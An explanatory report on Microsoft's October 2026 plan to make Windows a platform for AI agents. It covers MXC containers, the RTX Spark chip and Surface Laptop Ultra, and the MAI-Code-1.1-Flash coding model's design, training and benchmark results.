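# Microsoft's October 2026 plan to make Windows a platform for AI agents

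## What Microsoft announced and how it got there

"Windows for hybrid intelligence" is Microsoft's plan to make Windows a platform for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by opening files, running code or visiting websites. Hybrid intelligence is Microsoft's name for dividing the work between AI models on the user's computer and models in a data centre. Microsoft presented the plan at a livestreamed event at Dogpatch Studios in San Francisco on 7 October 2026. It was the company's first event for Windows and for Surface, its own brand of computers, in well over two years, according to Siegal's *Windows And Surface Event October 2026* (2026).

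The plan combines several pieces of software. Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant, will read files and take actions on a PC. A version of the coding model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash runs on the PC itself. A router decides whether a local or cloud model handles each request. Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, limit what an agent can access. Microsoft and five other manufacturers also launched PCs built around RTX Spark, a new Nvidia chip.

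### The basic concepts

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that run models in data centres usually bill by the token. Agents use a lot of tokens because at each step they reread their instructions, the files they have opened and the results of their earlier actions.

A cloud model runs in a data centre, and the PC sends it requests over the network. A local model runs on the PC itself, so it works without a connection and the user's data can stay on the machine. There is also no bill for tokens, though the user has paid for the hardware. The drawback is that the best models are too big for a laptop. A model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, is generally more capable but needs more memory and computing power.

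Two kinds of chip run AI models locally. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a low-power chip suited to small jobs that run for hours, such as blurring the background of a video call. Every machine sold as a Copilot+ PC, a label Microsoft introduced in 2024 for computers that meet a minimum specification for local AI, has an NPU. A graphics chip performs thousands of calculations at once. It draws far more power but handles large models much better, provided they fit in its memory. In many PCs the graphics chip has its own small memory. Unified memory is a single pool that the processor and graphics chip share, which gives a large model more room. The Surface Laptop Ultra, Microsoft's new RTX Spark laptop, comes with up to 128 gigabytes of unified memory. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* that this is enough for models of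 more than 120 billion parameters.

Microsoft's product names are confusing. Copilot is its general assistant for office work and everyday questions. GitHub Copilot is a separate assistant for coding, made by GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. Both are part of the plan, but GitHub Copilot was much further along on 7 October.

### On stage at Dogpatch Studios

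Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that four years into the AI boom, the industry has learned that "just having a model doesn't do much for anything" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). A model also needs external memory and a harness, the software that gives it context and carries out the actions it selects. Nadella claimed that Microsoft can supply all of this together with the PC.

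Pavan Davuluri, the executive vice president in charge of Windows and devices, described a version of Windows designed for agents that work for hours on their own, rather than only for applications that a person operates, as earlier versions were. In the announcement post, which a Windows forum reproduced as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft divides the necessary changes into containment, identity and manageability. Containment controls what an agent can access. Identity lets an IT department tell an agent's activity from the PC user's. Manageability connects both to the tools organisations already use to run their computers. Davuluri said IT departments will write the rules and Windows will enforce them on each employee's machine, Reuters reported in *Microsoft brings more AI to PCs as it challenges Apple* (2026).

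Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, used tax returns to show what an ordinary user might gain. In his example, Copilot gathers the files a return requires from across a laptop without using the cloud, which makes the job cheaper and faster. "Copilot now truly understands your PC," he said, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*. The word "now" was premature, because Microsoft's announcement post described the same abilities in the future tense. The post also made them subject to the user's permission.

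Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined Nadella to talk about the RTX Spark chip, which he called "a beast", and about MXC. He said agents are "a complete nonstarter" without MXC. Huang had a commercial interest in both. Nvidia makes the chip, its agent software OpenShell supports MXC, and Reuters noted that the Windows PC is one of the last big markets that Intel and AMD still dominate. Photographs on Microsoft's event page, *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026), show that Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, also appeared with the two chief executives.

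In the most concrete demonstration, Microsoft ran a 137-billion-parameter coding model on a PC in airplane mode, according to Quickenden (2026) in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence*. This shows that the model fits on a PC and runs without a network connection, but not how good its code is or how long a real task takes.

GitHub Copilot shows most clearly how the parts are meant to fit together. When a developer with a Surface Laptop Ultra asks it to fix a bug in a program, the router determines whether a local model can manage the task or whether it needs a larger one in the cloud. If the router selects the local model, the model runs on the laptop's graphics chip and the developer uses no cloud tokens. Fixing a bug also means running commands, for instance to test the program, and GitHub Copilot runs these inside a container with controlled access to files, networks and credentials.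 Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, stress that the software coordinates local and cloud models, so the developer need not manage any of this. Copilot is to follow a similar pattern for general tasks, with the user's files and recent activity as its context.

Some parts of the plan can be used without the others. Large local models need the new hardware or something similar. MXC works on Windows 11 generally, and developers can use the same containment settings on macOS and Linux, so an organisation could adopt it for agents that rely entirely on cloud models.

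By Microsoft's own estimates, people with RTX Spark laptops will still need the cloud half of the plan to use the best current models. Microsoft bills RTX Spark PCs as able to do what the best models could do a year ago, Millward reports. The company puts the lag at three months for desk-side machines built on DGX Station, a much more powerful Nvidia system.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft made me sit through AI buzzwords*, praised the new Windows Search and the Surface Laptop Ultra but found the presentation confusing and complained about the jargon surrounding them.

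### From the "agentic OS" to October

Davuluri had already described Windows as an "agentic OS" in a tweet and a blog post in November 2025. GeekWire, which later profiled him, called the customer backlash "quick and biting". That same month, Microsoft told business customers that Windows was "becoming the canvas for AI" in *Ignite 2025* (2025), a post for its annual Ignite conference.

Many users had already complained about Copilot's constant presence in Windows before they heard the phrase, Herrera recalls. Security experts had also warned about Recall, a searchable visual timeline of what a user has done on a PC, which Microsoft had promoted as a reason to buy a Copilot+ PC. During the October 2026 presentation, a writer on Siegal's live blog remarked on Microsoft's decision to double down on AI access to users' files after the Recall episode.

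Microsoft promoted Davuluri to executive vice president in March 2026, and he soon publicly committed to making Windows better and more reliable. His commitments included reforming the Insider programme, in which volunteers test early versions of Windows, and letting users move the taskbar. GeekWire judged that his team had largely kept them, to the delight of many long-time users.

Microsoft still planned to bring agents to Windows while it made the repairs. Thurrott's *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows*, an analysis from June 2026, links the repairs to the agent plans, and Davuluri's remarks support that reading. He told GeekWire that people would remain the users of Windows and that the system would "add these agentic workloads". He also said his team was working first on security, identity and other foundations, and leaving the visible interface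 for later. The direction had stayed the same since November, but Davuluri had changed how he talked about it and the order of the work.

Microsoft and Nvidia then announced the RTX Spark PCs on 31 May 2026, in Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026). Two days later Microsoft opened Build, its annual developer conference, where Nadella promoted local AI as "unmetered intelligence", meaning that a model running on the user's own PC has no per-token charge, unlike a cloud model. At Build Microsoft also released a preview of the MXC development kit and announced the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop computer for developers, as Foley (2026) reports in *Build 2026*. RTÉ reported that executives showed the Dev Box running a model of 120 billion parameters, which most PCs could not load.

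Observers at the time were unconvinced. Foley, who has covered Microsoft for decades, wrote that the company had been trying, and largely failing, to interest customers in local AI. Analysts told reporters that businesses might take a while to adopt the new machines. Stratechery's *The Nvidia AI PC, Project Solara, Microsoft AI* raised a more basic doubt, arguing that some local computation is nice to have but the AI that matters will run elsewhere. It also suggests that Nadella privately agrees, because a keynote showed little enthusiasm for Windows. That is a guess, and four months later Nadella gave Windows its own event. The doubt about where the important work will run is harder to dismiss, given the lag that Microsoft itself admits.

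On 25 September 2026, less than two weeks before the San Francisco event, Microsoft overhauled Copilot. In *The AI built for work*, Rubino (2026) described the change as a strategic reset, from a scattered set of assistants towards a single, simpler one. This gave Microsoft one Copilot to connect to Windows. By October, MXC was ready to leave preview and the RTX Spark PCs were ready for sale, and Microsoft could present its separate projects as one plan.

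### Why Microsoft wants AI on the PC

Microsoft moved early into generative AI, investing $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for a time the two had the closest partnership in the industry. Herrera writes that the alliance has since weakened, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the lead in the most advanced language models and Meta has established a position with its personal assistant, Muse. Nadella has meanwhile shifted Microsoft's focus from general consumer AI back towards business customers.

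Nadella's remark about models on their own also reflects Microsoft's commercial position. A company that does not make the best model has good reason to argue that the value lies in what surrounds the model. Microsoft owns much of that, including the operating system on most office PCs, the tools for managing those PCs, a large cloud service and GitHub. Herrera describes the strategy as a bet that a strong presence at every level of the technology will give Microsoft an edge. MXC fits this strategy because it gives Microsoft a role even when a rival makes the agent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex supported MXC at launch, and Anthropic's Claude Code is due to follow.

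The other motive is the cost of running AI in data centres, though reports differ on whose cost. The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple's Breakout Hit* reports that Microsoft told customers local AI would lower their bills. It also presents the plan as a response to the popularity of Apple's Mac mini among AI developers. Reuters emphasises the benefit to Microsoft, which could move some work from its expensive Azure data centres to machines whose hardware the customers pay for.

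Both accounts can be right, because the saving goes to whoever was paying for the computation. When a task moves to the PC, a customer who pays by the token saves money, but if the customer pays a fixed subscription, the saving goes to Microsoft. In a talk at Stanford University after Build, Nadella argued from the customer's side, offering unmetered intelligence as the answer to cloud token charges that are high and hard to sustain, according to Xu's Chinese-language report *微软CEO纳德拉*.

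Microsoft sells computation through Azure, so it earns no Azure revenue from a task that runs on a customer's laptop. It did not address this conflict at the event, but it evidently thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### What was ready on the day

Customers could use little of the plan on 7 October. MXC was the only major part that Microsoft declared generally available. The PCs were open for pre-order, with the Surface Laptop Ultra starting at $2,599. GitHub already offered HydraFusion, a router that picks one or more models for each task. The Windows version, which adds the choice between local and cloud models, was due as an experimental preview before the end of the month. The Copilot features, which would reach the most people and were the source of the tax example, had the vaguest release date. *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden,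 2026) reports that Microsoft is aiming the new features at Copilot+ PCs, so owners of other Windows machines may not get them.

The table is based on Millward's two reports, except for the local coding date, which comes from Nikoletich and Schaefer. Intune is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's devices.

| Announcement | Status on 7 October 2026 | Next step, as Microsoft gave it |
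|---|---|---|
| MXC for Windows 11 | Available | Support from more agents, among them Claude Code |
| Intune policies for MXC | Promised | "Soon" |
| New Windows Search | In testing with Windows Insiders | Optional link with Copilot in some markets later in 2026 |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, and RTX Spark PCs from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI | Open for pre-order | Shipping from 16 October |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Open for pre-order in the US | Shipping from November |
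| Windows machines built on Nvidia's DGX Station | Promised | First models later in 2026 |
| HydraFusion routing between local and cloud models | Promised | Experimental preview in October |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the PC | Presented | Local coding in GitHub Copilot by the end of October |
| Copilot's use of local files, actions and models | Promised | "In the coming months" |

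## The Surface Laptop Ultra and Nvidia's RTX Spark chip

The Surface Laptop Ultra, Microsoft's main showcase for local AI, went on sale on 16 October 2026, nine days after the San Francisco event. The cheapest version costs $2,599.99, but the version that can hold the models Microsoft advertises costs more than twice as much, mostly because of its memory.

### How the chip is built

RTX Spark is the brand name, and the first machines use a chip called N1X, which combines a processor and a graphics chip in one package. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the two as separate pieces of silicon, and a link named NVLink-C2C connects them, according to Notebookinfo's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 20-Core CPU Prozessor*. The processor has 20 cores that use designs from Arm, whose technology is also in nearly every smartphone. Ten are fast Cortex-X925 cores, and the other ten are smaller Cortex-A725 cores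 that save power.

The graphics chip has 6,144 cores from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each is much simpler than a processor core, but together they apply the same arithmetic operation to large blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the computation an AI model requires.

Nvidia also makes a smaller N1X with 18 processor cores and 5,120 graphics cores. It supports up to 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 128 for the full version. Both draw between 45 and 80 watts in a laptop, while the full version can draw 140 watts in a desktop. Two PCs with an "N1X" can therefore differ considerably in speed.

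A PC with a separate graphics card has to copy data to the card over PCI Express. The N1X's unified memory avoids this copying, but it only works well if the link between the processor and the graphics chip is fast. The DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI developers, uses a link called NVLink-C2C. *NVIDIA DGX™ Spark*, from the reseller Dalco, puts that link's bandwidth at five times that of fifth-generation PCI Express. Wccftech reports that RTX Spark is essentially the DGX Spark's chip adapted for consumer PCs.

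Nvidia advertises "up to 1 petaflop" of AI performance, or a thousand trillion calculations a second. The figure is for FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and so allows only 16 different values. Calculations at higher precision are slower. Microsoft says in a footnote on its *Surface Laptop Ultra* product page that the figure is theoretical and relies on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip calculations when a model's parameters contain zeros in a set pattern. Sparsity doubles the theoretical peak, so a model without those zeros can reach at most half a petaflop.

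### Memory size and memory speed

A model runs well only if all its parameters fit in memory, so memory capacity limits which models a PC can use. The space the parameters need, in bytes, is their number times the bits each one takes up, divided by eight. A model with 120 billion parameters, the size Microsoft advertises for the laptop, needs 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. Memory must also hold Windows, any open programs and the KV cache, which is the model's working memory of the text it has read, and the graphics chip can't use all of the memory. A model of this size is therefore too big for a 64-gigabyte laptop even at 4 bits and needs the 128-gigabyte version. The cheapest laptop, with 24 gigabytes, could hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and have 9 gigabytes left for everything else.

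How fast a model generates text depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. For each new token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses for that token. Dividing the bandwidth by the total size of those parameters gives the maximum number of tokens per second.

Nvidia's specifications for RTX Spark omit memory bandwidth, but it is probably close to the 273 gigabytes a second that Nvidia lists for the DGX Spark. Both use LPDDR5X memory, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) reports that RTX Spark has a 256-bit memory interface, the same width as the DGX Spark's. Faster memory chips would raise the bandwidth somewhat.

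At 273 gigabytes a second, the chip needs about 0.22 seconds to read 60 gigabytes. A 120-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token could therefore generate at most four or five tokens a second, a little slower than most people read. A mixture-of-experts model is much faster because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. If it uses 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters at a time, the chip reads 2.5 gigabytes per token and the limit rises to about 110 tokens a second. The model still takes up 60 gigabytes of memory, because the next token may need different parameters. This design suits RTX Spark, which has a lot of memory but only moderate bandwidth. Real speeds are below these limits, partly because the chip also has to read the KV cache.

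The chip's petaflop of computing power makes little difference while a model generates text. Generating one token with 5 billion parameters takes roughly 10 billion calculations, which the chip could do in 20 microseconds at half a petaflop. But it needs about 9 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so the graphics cores are idle nearly all that time. Computing power matters more while the model processes its input, because the chip can apply each parameter it loads to many input tokens at once. This helps agents because they process far more text than they generate.

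Generating images and video also depends heavily on computing power. According to Millward, Microsoft claims speeds about two times those of Apple's M5 Pro chip for producing a model's first token, four times for generating images and six times for generating video. None of these figures measures how fast a language model writes after the first token.

A PC with a separate graphics card usually has faster graphics memory than RTX Spark, but less of it. Nvidia's desktop GeForce RTX 5070 has the same number of graphics cores as the full N1X, and Android Authority notes that it has much more memory bandwidth and power. But it has only 12 gigabytes of memory. A model that fits in that memory should run faster than on RTX Spark. With a larger model, some of the parameters have to stay in the PC's main memory, and the slower connection to the card delays every token.

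A PC with only an NPU also shares its main memory, but a Copilot+ PC can have as little as 16 gigabytes, and an NPU has much less computing power than the N1X's graphics chip. The Surface Laptop Ultra has an NPU too, for small background jobs.

Cheaper RTX Spark machines may generate text more slowly. HotHardware mentioned rumours of N1 chips with a 128-bit memory interface, half as wide as the N1X's. With the same type of memory, that would roughly halve the maximum speed at which a given model can generate text. Nvidia's specifications so far list only the N1X.

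### Configurations and prices

The prices in the table come from Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration*. Microsoft also offers 48 or 64 gigabytes of memory and up to 2 terabytes of storage.

| Processor cores | Graphics cores | Unified memory | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5,120 | 24 GB | 512 GB | $2,599.99 |
| 20 | 6,144 | 32 GB | 1 TB | $3,699.99 |
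| 20 | 6,144 | 128 GB | 1 TB | $5,899.99 |

The two more expensive versions differ only in memory, so Microsoft charges $2,200 for an extra 96 gigabytes, or about $23 a gigabyte. Windows Central recommends the $3,699.99 version as a starting point for most advanced users. That version is an awkward choice for local AI because it has the full chip but only 8 gigabytes more memory than the cheapest laptop.

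Every version has a 15-inch touchscreen and the same ports, including three USB-C ports, HDMI and an SD card reader. TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with the Nvidia RTX Spark chip* criticises the cheapest version for having only 512 gigabytes of storage, of which Windows takes up about 100. Several downloaded AI models will quickly fill the rest, although owners can upgrade the drive. Microsoft suggests the ordinary Surface Laptop for people who mostly browse, stream and use office programs.

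### The Dev Box and other RTX Spark machines

The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, Microsoft's desktop for developers, starts at $5,999.99 and has 128 gigabytes of unified memory, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box packs 128GB unified memory* (2026). Microsoft sells it only in the United States, on its website.

The Dev Box costs $100 more than the laptop with the same amount of memory, and the buyer has to supply a screen and keyboard. The extra money mainly buys better cooling. Microsoft says in *Introducing Surface RTX Spark Dev Box* that the machine can handle 100 watts of heat, which keeps performance steady during long training runs. That is more than the 80 watts the chip can draw in a laptop, but less than the 140 watts Nvidia allows in desktops. The Dev Box also has an Ethernet port and comes with programming tools, including the command-line version of GitHub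 Copilot.

Microsoft had promised to ship the Dev Box in November. Its store was still taking pre-orders on 16 November, and it is unclear whether any customers received one before the end of the month.

RTX Spark laptops from the five other manufacturers include HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 and the ASUS ProArt P16. Notebookinfo, a German comparison site, lists ten laptops with the 20-core chip, starting at €3,299.

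The first DGX Station machines for Windows will include the Dell Pro Precision and the HP ZGX Fury AI Station, according to Millward. They use Nvidia's much larger GB300 chip to run models that would otherwise need a data centre.

### What reviewers found

Reviewers generally liked the Surface Laptop Ultra's local AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* calls RTX Spark powerful for AI models, and TechRadar rates both its local AI and its graphics as very good. *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (Killian, 2026) found "outstanding local AI performance" in HP's laptop, which uses the same chip. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* found games a weaker point.

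Reviewers were less impressed by the processor. Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, found it fast when a program spreads its work over many cores but disappointing on a single core, which many everyday programs rely on. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* puts Apple ahead on processor speed, though Nvidia's graphics results were exceptional.

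Microsoft claims the battery lasts up to 15 hours for video or 12 hours for web browsing, based on its own tests of a pre-production laptop at modest screen brightness. Barr (2026) reported in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* that the 128-gigabyte version lasted a working day. But Hellard called the battery life mediocre, Tom's Hardware said it could be better, and TechRadar found it "drastically shorter" than the MacBook Pro's.

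Neither of Microsoft's battery tests involved running an AI model, which uses far more power than playing a video. Laptop makers generally keep batteries below 100 watt-hours, the usual airline limit. With the chip drawing its full 80 watts, a battery of that size would last little more than an hour, so an agent will need mains power for a long job. But the laptop averaged 99.6% of its plugged-in performance when unplugged in Microsoft's tests across 20 benchmarks, and Barr also praised how well it ran on battery.

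Tom's Hardware also complained about a lot of fan noise. The laptop weighs 4.5 pounds (about 2 kilograms), which is heavy for its size. The reviewer attributed the weight to the cooling that a chip for AI models needs.

The reviewers disagreed most about who should buy the laptop. Barr called it possibly the best laptop he had used all year and said it gave him his best excuse yet to try local models, though it had not won him over to agents. Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, thought it was very nearly the best alternative to a MacBook Pro. TechRadar considered it a waste of money for anyone except creative professionals who need strong graphics and use a lot of local AI. Tom's Hardware saw nothing new in it for ordinary users, because Windows did not yet take advantage of the chip. That criticism is fair, because the laptop went on sale before the Copilot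 features it was supposed to run, but Microsoft could address it with later updates.

### Running software written for Intel-type chips

Most Windows programs are built for x86 chips, the family that Intel and AMD make. Arm cores use different instructions. Some developers release Arm versions of their programs, which run at full speed. For the rest, Windows has a built-in emulator, Prism, which translates x86 instructions into Arm ones, though programs run somewhat slower this way.

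Tom's Hardware found that Windows on Arm worked better on this laptop than ever before. Its reviewer credited years of work by Microsoft and Qualcomm, whose chips power most other Arm-based Windows laptops. Barr also found more Arm versions of programs than in the past, but had trouble with emulation. Some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on any x86 machine, and not just the first time he opened them. He also ran into some software bugs.

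Emulation doesn't work for drivers, the software that lets Windows control a device such as a scanner, so they need Arm versions of their own. Microsoft advises people who depend on specialised drivers, plug-ins or older utilities to check that they work before buying the laptop. For an office with old equipment, a missing driver is a more serious obstacle than a slow-loading game.

AI developers should have an easier time because much of their software uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics chips, and CUDA runs on RTX Spark without emulation.

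## MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the coding model

GitHub Copilot's local coding depends on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a small model that Microsoft built for everyday programming. The first version, MAI-Code-1-Flash (1.0), appeared on 2 June 2026, the opening day of Build, and version 1.1 entered GitHub Copilot on 11 August. Both ran in the cloud. In October, Microsoft presented a compressed version of 1.1 in San Francisco that runs on a PC.

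Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models, says in its post *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) that developers can download the PC version and pay nothing for the work it does locally. It recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory. Only the $5,899.99 version of the Surface Laptop Ultra has that much. Vijayan's *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (4 November 2026) shows GitHub Copilot using the model on an RTX Spark PC to search a project for unused code and obsolete settings and write a plan for removing them.

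The 137-billion-parameter model that Microsoft ran in airplane mode on 7 October was almost certainly from this family. Microsoft lists version 1.0 at 137 billion parameters and version 1.1 at 138 billion. The extra billion may be for the part that reads images.

### A mixture of experts

The model uses only 5 billion of its 138 billion parameters, or 3.6%, for each token, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, such as the line that defines a variable. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. These networks usually hold most of a large model's parameters.

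A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a small component called a gate to choose among them. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. The gate multiplies the token's vector by a table of numbers learned in training, which produces one score for each expert.
2. The gate selects the few experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1.
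3. The selected experts process the vector, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, adds the results together and passes the sum on. The gate in the next layer then makes its own choice.

The layer's output is y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The sum covers only the selected experts. For example, if a layer has 64 experts and the gate selects two, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's, and the layer does not run the other 62. These numbers are illustrative because the model card does not give the real ones.

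The word "expert" is a little misleading, because an expert seldom corresponds to a subject such as Python or databases. The gates and experts are trained together, and two neighbouring tokens in the same line of code can go to different experts. Developers usually have to correct the gates during training to spread tokens widely. Otherwise a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest get very little training.

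This design cuts the computation for each token by a factor of about 28, but the model still needs memory for all its parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 276 gigabytes, more than twice the most memory available in a Surface Laptop Ultra. The PC version therefore depends on quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

The model can take in 256,000 tokens at once, a limit known as its context length. An agent's instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its commands must all fit within that limit. Version 1.1 also accepts images, which 1.0 did not, so a developer can supply a screenshot and ask for a web page that looks like it. In Microsoft's internal test of that task, 1.1 succeeded 42.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku did slightly better than the other two on Vision2Web,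 a harder test of building websites from images, but all three scored below 14%.

### Training inside GitHub Copilot

Microsoft started from a compressed version of its larger reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, taken partway through that model's training. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Microsoft then trained the smaller model in three steps. It first used a modest set of instructions and agent tasks to make the model follow directions and formats reliably. Next, it trained the model on about 2 million synthetic agent tasks, running from simple to complex. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the training system grades the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to good grades more likely. This step used more than 150,000 practice environments,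 according to the model card.

Microsoft trained the model with the same harness that GitHub Copilot uses for its customers. A harness has its own tools for searching files, editing code and running commands, and each tool takes requests in a particular form. A model trained without these tools may call them incorrectly or waste steps working out what they do. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) argues that training in the harness makes the model unusually well suited to GitHub Copilot. The claim is plausible, but the same training may make the model less effective in other coding tools.

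The training method seems to transfer to other work. Microsoft trained version 1.0 further on spreadsheet tasks in Excel. In user feedback, the resulting model was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026).

Microsoft also trained the model to reply briefly to simple requests and reason longer about hard ones. Neither model card explains how. A common method is to give a higher grade to the shorter of two correct solutions. The results for version 1.0 fit Microsoft's description. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), version 1.0 used an average of 10,800 tokens per task on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and 28,000 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Haiku 4.5 used similar amounts on the two benchmarks, 27,300 and 29,800.

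Microsoft AI said the model solved "harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens" than Haiku, but the 60% reduction was on the easier benchmark, and the reduction on SWE-Bench Pro was 6%.

Microsoft also tested version 1.0 on 186 trick questions, including familiar puzzles with a crucial detail reversed. The model scored 85.8% overall but less than 50% on questions where a well-known method leads to the wrong answer. Programmers face the same problem when a bug looks like a common one but has a different cause.

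### Is version 1.1 cheaper, faster and briefer?

At release, Microsoft AI claimed that version 1.1 used 25% fewer tokens per task than 1.0, produced them 25% faster and cost a quarter as much.

The price claim is nearly exact. AI Agents Guide's *Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash Review* lists version 1.0 at provisional prices of about $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. AnotherWrapper's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp vs MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* lists version 1.1 at $0.20 and $1.20, a drop of about 73% for both.

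Whether the model uses fewer tokens depends on the task. On SWE-Bench Verified, the average fell by 20%, from 10,800 to 8,600. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, it rose by 20%, from 14,200 to 17,000, but version 1.1 also solved many more of the tasks, so the extra tokens may have been worthwhile. Microsoft's 25% figure refers to real use in GitHub Copilot, where the mix of tasks is different, so the benchmarks can't confirm or refute it. Even with 20% more tokens, an answer on Terminal-Bench costs about a third of what it did, because the price per token is a little over a quarter of what it was.

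The speed claim is the hardest to check, because Microsoft gave a percentage but no tokens-per-second figure for either version. A cloud model's speed also depends on the data centre's hardware and how busy it is. The claim does not cover the PC version, whose speed depends on the PC's memory bandwidth.

### Benchmark scores

SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. SWE-Bench Pro has the same format, but its problems are longer, come from a wider range of projects, and often require changes to several files. In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line on jobs such as compiling a program or repairing a server's configuration, and tests check the machine's final state.

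The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from the June model card and the others from the August one.

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72.6 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No score | 51.2 | 35.2 | No score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 60.7 |

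The main improvement in version 1.1 is the 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI says it concentrated on command-line work because developers had asked for it. The gain on SWE-Bench Verified is five problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Haiku 4.5's score on the same benchmark rose by 3.2 points between the June and August model cards, even though the model had not changed. Small changes in the test setup evidently affect the score more than the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 does.

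Microsoft ran all these tests itself, in the harness it had used to train its own models. That is a fair way to predict how the models will perform in GitHub Copilot, but it gives Microsoft's models an advantage over Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini. The August model card also lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the training data, so the model was trained on problems very similar to those in the test, though not necessarily the same ones. Microsoft's large lead on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore overstate how much better the model is at programming in general.

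### How it compares with its rivals

Data from actual use show a smaller lead over the same two models. In *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, a post for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, Xu (2026) compared developers who chose different models between 2 June and 24 July. After ten minutes of editing, they had kept 2% less of the code from Haiku 4.5 and 3% less from GPT-5.4 Mini than from MAI-Code-1-Flash. By the time they committed their work (saved a finished change to the project's history), the difference was 8% for both.

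When developers committed their work, they had kept 3% more code from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna than from MAI-Code-1-Flash, and 6% more from Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). But both models are larger than Microsoft's and generated more tokens per exchange, 67% more for Luna and 94% more for Kimi. Developers also needed more exchanges with both before they had something to commit.

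Developers may choose a larger model for harder work, which could skew these comparisons, so Microsoft also ran an experiment in which GitHub Copilot assigned the models. Developers were 11% less likely to return within two days if they got Haiku instead of MAI-Code-1-Flash, and 6% less likely if they got GPT-5.4 Mini. Xu reports no such experiment for Luna or Kimi. The August model card also omits both, although Microsoft's data had shown about two weeks earlier that they were stronger competitors than Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini.

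Version 1.1 probably closed some of that gap. Developers kept 4% more of its code than of 1.0's, according to Microsoft AI.

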